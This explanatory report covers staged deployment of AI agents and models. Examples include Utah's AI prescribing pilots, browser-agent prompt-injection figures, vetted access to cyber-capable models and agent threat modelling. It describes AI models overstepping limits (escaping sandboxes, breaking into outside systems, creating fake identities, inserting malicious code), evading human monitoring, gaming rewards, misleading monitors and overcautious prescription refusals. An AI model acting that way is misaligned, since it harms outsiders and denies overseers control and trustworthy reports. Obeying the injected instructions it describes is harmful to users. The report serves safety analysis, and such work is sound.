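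The reviewers also worked from the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug, or the agent never asked about a symptom, the reviewing doctor could easily miss it too. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether Doctronic should be required to have access to the records held by a patient's regular doctor. The slides for the board list better access to records and outside checks of the reported data among the changes to the pilot.

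Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its agent and the doctors disagreed, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring about the first phase as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about the agent itself, because a doctor had to authorise every renewal. A dangerous recommendation would have hurt someone only if the doctor had missed it as well.

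Overcaution was the most common kind of disagreement, occurring in about 9 of every 100 requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, however, quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Tuning would also change the system the doctors had reviewed, and the agreement has no rule that restarts a phase after an update.

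### How many errors the reviews could miss

If doctors find no serious error in 250 cases, the 95% upper limit on the serious error rate is about 1.2%, by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors. If they also find none in phase two, the limit for all 1,250 cases falls to 0.24%, or 24 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. Both limits double if the reviewers notice only half of the serious errors.

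An error rate of up to 24 in 10,000 might be acceptable for acne cream but not for blood thinners. Under the new rule, clean results for vitamins and eye drops don't count towards the group that includes blood thinners, so 250 clean renewals in that group still couldn't rule out an error rate of 120 in 10,000 (1.2%).

The protection is weakest in phase three. Suppose the agent makes five wrong renewals in a month. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), and a 5% sample has a 23% chance. The chance would reach 95% only if the agent made 29 wrong renewals with a 10% sample, or 59 with a 5% sample. The review is also monthly, so a patient may have been taking the wrong drug for weeks before anyone checks the renewal.

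The quarterly analysis of escalated cases doesn't fill this gap, because the agent escalates cases it recognises as difficult. The analysis misses the more worrying cases, where the agent approved a renewal without noticing a problem. Doctronic could get more from the same number of reviews by checking every renewal of the most dangerous drugs and very few vitamin renewals.

All of these reviews check decisions rather than patient outcomes. Doctronic has to report harm it learns of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. The pilot also has no comparison group. Doctronic points out in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient, so the agent may be more careful than the process it replaces. Pavelle, the company's other founder, argues that patients also come to harm when they run out of a drug and can't easily renew it. Both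 points are plausible, but agreement rates don't show whether patients are better off. After three months, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

### Objections from doctors

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every renewal calls for clinical judgement, because the patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the treatment. A patient who keeps renewing without a proper assessment could stay on a poor treatment for years.

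The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. These reviews are a good reason not to suspend phase one, but they don't answer the board's objection to later phases, when the patient could have the pills before a doctor has seen the case. Doctronic's reply, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, also relied on doctors' oversight of every prescription in the first phase, though it promised that doctors would stay involved throughout.

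The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to the later phases more directly, writing that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) disputed that renewals are low-risk administrative work. The drug list supports this point for some drugs and undermines it for others, which is another reason to set different gates for different drugs.

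In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello, a health-policy professor at Stanford, warned that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it got at the start. Doctronic hopes to expand its drug list, and Pavelle has mentioned injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs as candidates once the system has proved safe. So far, though, the state has narrowed the pilot, removing two drugs and making phase two harder to reach.

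Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. Each renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor. In the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". An injured patient can still sue. Because the named doctor may have had nothing to do with the case, the name on the prescription is weaker evidence of supervision than it looks.

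By spring 2026, an outside red team had found potential vulnerabilities when users deliberately tried to manipulate Doctronic's AI. The state replied that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops are the stronger part of the reply, provided that software outside the model enforces the drug list. The point about typical users doesn't answer the red team's finding, which concerned deliberate manipulation. Someone who lies convincingly about their symptoms or blood tests might still get a permitted drug that is dangerous for them, and a doctor who sees only the agent's notes might approve it.

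### Where the pilot stood in autumn 2026

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the launch. The state may have been waiting for better evidence, or few patients may have used the service. Either way, the agent hadn't yet sent a renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval, so the pilot had produced no direct evidence about how it performs alone.

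The agreement was for 12 months from signing, until October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that renewal is not automatic and that it must decide on any continuation. Under the new gate, a common group such as blood-pressure drugs may reach 250 prescriptions fairly quickly, but a group of less common drugs may not reach that number within a year. The state would then have to extend the pilot, leave those drugs in phase one or lower its standard. Leaving them in phase one would be safest, and patients could still use the service.

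### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, before Doctronic had publicly reported any phase-two results, Utah announced three more pilots. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises their terms. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans at first. Nolla Health goes further than either, because its app can prescribe a drug the patient has never taken.

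The app treats mild to moderate acne in adults. It scores the acne from photographs of the face at five angles and picks a cream or gel from a short approved list. It can't prescribe pills, and it has to reject or escalate severe cases and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. In a renewal, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. The acne app makes the diagnosis as well as choosing the drug, so it could treat a rash that isn't acne.

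Two kinds of evidence supported this step. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. It also reports that practising physicians and dermatologists reviewed the pilot's design before approval. The agreement figure comes from the company itself, and the design review is an opinion about a plan. Doctronic's results add very little because they come from another company's system doing a different task.

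The state's better argument is that mistakes in this pilot would be less severe. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, told KPCW that acne is common and "comparatively low risk" (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). A wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrong renewal of a blood thinner, even though permission to start a drug sounds broader than permission to renew one. It is therefore reasonable to allow the pilot with less evidence, as long as the state doesn't later treat it as evidence that AI can safely start patients on riskier drugs.

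Nolla's gate is also stricter than Doctronic's:

| Pilot | Length of first phase | Result needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients originally, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | More than 98% agreement |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's 91% score would fail both numerical gates, while its 97% score would pass Nolla's but fail Legion's. A gate therefore needs a rule for counting second opinions as well as a minimum score.

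Two doctors will review each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first phase, according to Holland & Knight. In the second phase, which ASCO AI in Oncology puts at 500 patients, the app will send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and doctors will review all of them afterwards, though accounts differ on whether the reviews will be daily or weekly. In the third phase, doctors will review a sample of at least 10%.

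A trial of 100 patients is small. If doctors would agree with the app only 92% of the time in the long run, it would still have an 18% chance of scoring at least 95% on 100 prescriptions. The rule about hard stops, the conditions that force the app to refuse or call a doctor, is a weaker test than it sounds because it covers only patients who ought to be stopped. If there are ten of these among the first 100 and the app stops them all, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients in the long run. Outside auditors are supposed to stress-test the hard stops, and they could easily test many more cases by using simulated patients. If the app stopped 300 out of 300, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall to about 1%, at least for patients like the simulated ones.

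Nolla's pilot also has a clear rule for reducing the app's autonomy, which Doctronic's original agreement lacked. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to report any severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. The app then immediately loses its permission to prescribe alone, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy.

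## How AI companies release agents and models in stages

AI companies released models in stages before they sold agents. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions over the following months. According to RubicOnline (2026), the full model was out by November, the feared harm never occurred, and researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the risk to get attention. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), set out OpenAI's early advice on agents. They recommended testing an agent in conditions as close as possible to real use, requiring a person's approval for high-stakes actions, barring some actions outright, and making agents stop periodically until a person reauthorises them.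 They didn't cover how to stop attackers from hijacking an agent, which they expected to be a significant challenge.

OpenAI could widen access to GPT-2 at each stage but couldn't withdraw a version after publishing it, because anyone could download it. A company that keeps a model on servers it controls can withdraw access as well as widen it.

### A browser agent's first year

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, using the accounts the user is already logged in to. Any web page or email it opens could contain a prompt injection. Anthropic's staff tried early versions on their own calendars and expense reports. On 26 August 2025, the company gave the extension to 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its premium plans. It asked for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive.

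Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports red-team tests run before the pilot, with 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. The new safeguards stopped that attack. They also cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific types of attack, such as instructions hidden in invisible form fields.

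Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). He praised Anthropic for being open about the risks, but doubted that anyone could build such an extension safely. He also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about those risks.

The 11.2% figure is for an experimental mode in which the agent acted without asking. By default, it asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and Anthropic had blocked it from financial sites. The rate is also per attack, so a user's risk depends on how many attacks the agent encounters. In the experimental mode, the chance that at least one of ten independent attacks would succeed is about 70% (1 − 0.888¹⁰ ≈ 0.70). Willison's objection therefore seems right about that mode. In the default mode,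 safety depends largely on whether people read the confirmation requests, and the experiment with Claude Code's testers suggests that many soon stop reading them.

Anthropic argued that it needed a pilot because internal tests can't reproduce how people really browse. A pilot with 1,000 users can show how people browse, but it reveals less about how attackers behave, because criminals have little reason to target so few people.

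Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) gives the dates of the first five stages:

| Date | Who could use it | What else widened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, which continue while the user is in another tab |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Work across several tabs at once |
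| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks; whole workflows after one approval of a plan |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Claude Code can use the browser; companies can restrict which sites the agent visits |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, as a general release | Action without approval at each step, with automatic checks |

In 2025 the number of users grew most. The general release reached the same paid plans that already had the test version, so it mainly increased the agent's autonomy. But the number of users and the agent's autonomy sometimes increased together, as in November, when many more people got the agent on the same day that it became able to run on a schedule.

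The September notes list new features but no new attack figures, although the number of users had grown tenfold.

### What the attack figures measured

Anthropic published new figures with the November expansion, and again at the general release in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. It used a different test each time:

| Test | Agent and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|
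| August 2025: 123 cases | Pilot version, no safeguards | 23.6% |
| | Pilot version, pilot safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025: automated attacker combining known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5, no safeguards | 8.0% |
| | Opus 4.5, pilot safeguards | 7.6% |
| | Opus 4.5, November safeguards | 1.4% |
| August 2026: stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5, no safeguards | 17.6% |
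| | Opus 4.5, November safeguards | 16.7% |
| | Opus 5, no safeguards | 3.8% |
| | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, all safeguards | 0% |
| | Fable 5, all safeguards | 0.3% |

Only rows from the same test are comparable, so the fall from 11.2% to 1.4% doesn't show how much safer the agent became between August and November. In the Opus 4.5 rows, the November safeguards stopped more than 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on the November test, but only about 5% on the harder one. They were apparently good at recognising the techniques Anthropic already knew about, but not others. Anthropic also changed how it ran the model and judged the results, which may explain part of the difference.

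Anthropic therefore expanded access in November based on an attack success rate of 1.4%, when better attackers could have beaten the same model and safeguards about one time in six. It warned at the time that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk, and it has since published the higher rate. The 1.4% rate was also for its best model, while Anthropic reported 2.4% for Haiku 4.5, which had become the extension's default in October.

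By the general release, no attack from the original test succeeded against the newest models, even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test. This was sensible because Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library it uses in training, which can make an old test easier for each new model even if attackers' latest methods work as well as ever. An operator that relies on a vendor's attack figures should ask how recent the attacks are and who wrote them.

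The rates of 0% and 0.3% apply when two safeguards are running. One scans web content for hidden instructions, and the other checks each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a setting called "Skip all approvals", in which nothing checks the actions, so a user who chooses it can't count on those rates. In every mode, Anthropic prohibits the agent from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files.

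Anthropic has loosened one restriction since the pilot by letting the agent open financial sites with the user's permission, according to its *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Even after general release, Anthropic strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts or handle medical information, so the company doesn't recommend it for high-stakes work.

### Choosing who gets a model

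A company can also stage a release by restricting who may use a model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that models with these abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers who would release them carelessly, so defenders needed to start fixing flaws before that happened. The company said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

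This was at least the second stage. Anthropic had already tested the model internally and with an even smaller outside group, whose feedback shaped the launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Logan Graham, who leads the company's red team, expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months.

The Decoder describes a test using flaws in Firefox, in which Anthropic's previous model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Sceptics compared the announcement to GPT-2. RubicOnline reports that the security firm AISLE ran the flaws Anthropic had publicised through eight small, cheap models, and all eight detected them. This weakens the claim that only Mythos could see these flaws, but it does not show that the small models were equally dangerous. Recognising a flaw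 that someone else has already located is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, and detecting a flaw is not the same as exploiting it.

### How access to Mythos widened

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed the safeguards needed to release such abilities to everyone.

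A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the approved partners, but its classifiers send riskier security and biology requests to a weaker model. In the earlier announcement, Anthropic had said it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise. The ones it released were strong but imprecise, because it deliberately set them to block many harmless requests. The two announcements are still less contradictory than they look, because the public got the model without most of its security abilities.

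Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the evidence for the release was more than 1,000 hours of testing that had produced no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of the abilities the safeguards block). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations took part in the red-teaming.

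Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic states in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary coding work more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

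Nobody had agreed beforehand on what should trigger this demotion. Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that if it did, nobody could release a new frontier model. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they go beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how much skill they take to use, and how easily someone could discover them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A company has an interest in a scale that makes its own failures look minor, but even an imperfect scale would let companies and governments agree in advance on what justifies a recall.

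In August, Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5's results but not to the model itself. Business customers can have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because they can then try to steer the model towards an attack. The restriction applies the principle of least privilege to users. The arrangement works only if customers scan their own code, since a list of flaws in somebody else's software would be useful to an attacker.

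On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of direct access for security professionals, each including the updated Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the conditions:

| Level | Who qualifies | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Teams protecting their own systems, small security firms, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
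| Red Team Access | Internal and government red teams, and testing firms, but not individuals | Also simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Also testing high-risk systems such as power grids and flight software |

Anthropic tested the access levels by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each. For a user with no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. If each challenge counts as a single observation, the result for users with no special access is still consistent with up to about 26% of such challenges getting past the block.

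The test shows that the levels differ in what they let through, but it doesn't cover the vetting, which matters more at the higher levels. The safeguards still block an approved red team from doing a few things, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise Anthropic relies on having approved the right people and on monitoring what they do.

Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, which is good evidence that the programme is useful but only indirect evidence that wider access is safe. To judge safety, Anthropic would also need to know how often approved users misused the model or had their credentials stolen.

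### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI started with a larger, less restricted group. It launched its programme in February, alongside a model that could work alone on complex tasks for hours or days (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity automatically to get fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work. In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, Help Net Security, 2026). Those in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to analyse programs without their source code. OpenAI might restrict customers whose settings prevent it from seeing how they use the model.

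Later that month, OpenAI opened the programme to vetted government bodies at every level. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said the company shouldn't be among the "sole determinants" of who gets its tools, Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. But OpenAI still decides who passes its vetting. An identity check is also a weak safeguard by itself, because knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what they intend. It is mainly useful for making misuse easier to trace.

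By June, the two companies' approaches had become similar. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm without access may be unable to match the products of one that has it, so each access restriction also affects competition among defenders.

In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-secured systems or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate it before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical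 cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra had reached the critical level and would soon be released broadly, with only trusted testers getting its strongest security abilities at first. CNA's *OpenAI commits $1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that OpenAI unveiled Astra two days later and acknowledged that the model sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. Under OpenAI's framework, an unacceptable risk can lead to either a delay or more safeguards, so the company could release Astra with restrictions even though the model had crossed the highest threshold.

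Anthropic was loosening its own safeguards in the same week. It said its updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over security. Customers had complained about refusals of legitimate requests, so the drop may reflect better classifiers. But Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to go public and needed to show investors fast growth. An interruption rate measures how often a safeguard acts, so judging the change also requires knowing how many dangerous requests now get through.

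### Use inside the companies

Before any public release, a company's own staff use the model and run automated tests on it. This stage has few users, but the model's permissions can be very wide. For example, an agent that helps build its developer's next model may have access to code and research systems that no customer could give it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release but which staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

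Internal testing has already harmed outsiders. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Shavit and colleagues had warned in 2023 that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents. The estimated blast radius of an internal test therefore has to include everyone the agent could reach if the sandbox failed.

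OpenAI slowed Astra's release and moved work on it into isolated environments with restricted tools and network access. Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the story, which cites more than two dozen people. They worried that models rewarded for passing tests learn to game the rewards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted training to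 stop. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes another option, offering the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The employees are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a journalist, but their account fits the incidents the companies themselves disclosed. Anthropic is also right that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, because this prevents misuse by customers but doesn't stop an agent from escaping a test or deceiving the researchers who rely on it.

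### Who outside a company can check its gates

Governments and specialist testers can check some agents and models, usually because the company gives them access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during security tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions.

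After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to give US government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners can run their own tests before a broad release. This is a useful check before public release, but employees may have been using the model for months by then. The public also often learns the results from the company that was tested. For example, Anthropic itself reported that government researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

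The June order showed that a government can halt a release within hours. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives also complained about ad hoc decisions. In the same article, the start-up founder Siméon Campos warned that companies might game any benchmarks regulators adopted. Regulators could make this harder by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly.

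Outside researchers can attack a product once it is public, as Amazon's researchers did, and Anthropic now invites them to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. A hospital or bank can also plant harmless prompt injections on its own test pages to see whether the browser agent obeys them. Outsiders can't run these tests on a model that only the developer's staff can use. In November, the public learned of the employees' concerns because the employees spoke to a journalist, and Representative Greg Casar argued that Americans deserved to hear from them directly. Testimony would help, but an inspector would also need to see internal agents' permissions and activity logs.

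## How a threat model for an agent is built and goes out of date

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using a threat model to choose test scenarios for an agent. They also advise operators to build the threat model while planning the deployment, because adding an agent can greatly change the risks to an existing system. If the threat model omits a danger, the tests the agent must pass before the next stage of deployment will probably omit it too.

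### A threat model for a procurement agent

In the agencies' procurement scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and checks those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to depend on its decisions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

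Suppose the organisation is a hospital. The minor tool tracks deliveries, a budgeting agent forecasts spending from the procurement agent's reports, and a payment agent pays every invoice the procurement agent approves.

The hospital starts by listing what it needs to protect: money, suppliers' bank details, suppliers' confidential bids, and the supply of medicines, since a late order could hurt patients even if nothing is stolen. The logs also belong on the list, because misleading logs delay the discovery of the attack in the agencies' scenario. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

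Next, the hospital lists the routes harm could take. The agent reads suppliers' emails and invoices, takes requests from staff, gets messages from other agents, and uses credentials that somebody could steal. Each tool adds two more routes, its results and its description. A tool can return any text, including instructions, and the agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool under almost the same name as a real one and wait for an agent to pick it.

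The hospital then marks the trust boundaries, the points where information or a request passes from something it controls less to something it trusts more. A supplier's email and a result from the delivery tracker each cross one when they enter the agent's prompt. The procurement agent's approval crosses another on its way to the payment agent. This boundary is easy to miss because the hospital owns both agents, but once an attacker has taken over the procurement agent, its approvals are no more trustworthy than an email from the attacker.

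With the boundaries marked, the hospital can go through everyone and everything that might cause harm:

| Source of harm | What could happen | Safeguard | Assumption behind the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A fake supplier emails new bank details, with hidden instructions telling the agent to accept them | The payment system pays only accounts that staff have confirmed by phone | Staff call the number already on file |
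| Malicious user | A manager has the agent split one large order into several small ones to avoid sign-off | The purchasing system adds up each person's orders over a month | The system knows who made each request |
| Compromised tool | The delivery tracker returns an instruction to change a contract | The agent can read contracts but can't edit them | Software checks the agent's permissions at every call |
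| The agent itself | To keep the shelves full, it pays for goods that never arrived | The payment system requires a matching delivery record | The agent can't create delivery records |
| Another agent | The budgeting agent misreads a total and raises the spending limit | Only the finance director can change limits | No agent has the finance director's login |

The assumptions in the last column are the part that goes out of date, and each should be specific enough for somebody to check. No test would settle whether "the agent is secure", but an administrator can find out in a few minutes whether any agent has the finance director's login. In the agencies' scenario, the assumption in the third row fails. The organisation checked the agent's permissions at deployment and never again, so nobody noticed that they were far too broad.

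Two safeguards may rest on the same assumption and fail together. The agencies recommend requiring several agents to approve moderately risky actions. Suppose the hospital's procurement and budgeting agents each accept 5% of fake invoices. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.25% of the fakes. But if the budgeting agent sees only the procurement agent's summary of the invoice, it will nearly always agree, and the hospital will pay close to 5% of the fakes. The hospital could give the budgeting agent the original invoice, though two agents built on the same model may still make the same mistakes.

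The hospital also has to decide which rows deserve the most work. One useful measure is how much it could lose before anyone noticed. If it pays a supplier $200,000 a month and an attacker changes the bank details, the hospital might not find out until the supplier complains two months later. By then the hospital would have lost $400,000. A weekly check of changed bank details would cut that loss to about $50,000, though the attack would be just as likely.

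### Published methods for finding gaps

A table like this contains only what its writers thought of. The agencies recommend checking it against up-to-date lists of known risks and attacks, and analysing the system as a whole.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, includes these risks in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026: hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust in agents, and rogue agents. Checking the hospital's table against this list would reveal at least two gaps.

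One gap is memory. If the agent keeps notes on suppliers, a single malicious email could leave a note that a certain company needs no further checks. The agent might act on that note weeks later, after staff have deleted the email. The other gap is misplaced trust in the agent. The safeguard against fake bank details depends on staff calling the number on file, but a busy clerk may well ask the agent for the number and call whatever it gives them.

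ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American research non-profit MITRE, groups attack techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as gathering information, gaining access or stealing data. The hospital can use it to set out the delivery-tracker attack step by step, which a list of risks doesn't do. The attacker finds out which tracker the hospital uses, compromises the company that makes it, waits for the agent to call the tool, gets the agent to read the contracts, and then gets it to change them. Each step is a chance to detect or stop the attack, but the hospital can't do much about the first two, so it should concentrate on the others.

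The agencies warn that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language-model applications focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss some attacks unique to agents. OWASP's agentic list fills part of this gap, and ATLAS began adding techniques aimed at agents in 2025. But both mostly record attacks that people have already carried out or demonstrated, so checking every item doesn't prove that an operator has considered every possible attack.

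System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with the losses an organisation can't accept. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they get, then considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For the hospital, one such action is approving a payment:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
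|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A supplier of anaesthetics stops deliveries because of an unpaid invoice |
| Someone takes it when they shouldn't | The hospital pays a fake invoice |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The hospital pays before anyone has checked the goods |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Monthly payments continue after the contract ends |

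The analyst then looks for causes, which may involve no attacker and no faulty part. Suppose the delivery tracker goes down for a week. As designed, the payment system blocks payment for goods with no delivery record, the agent waits, and the anaesthetics supplier stops sending goods to a customer that hasn't paid. The hospital then has to cancel operations. A table of attackers would not have revealed this, because the cause is one of the hospital's own safeguards.

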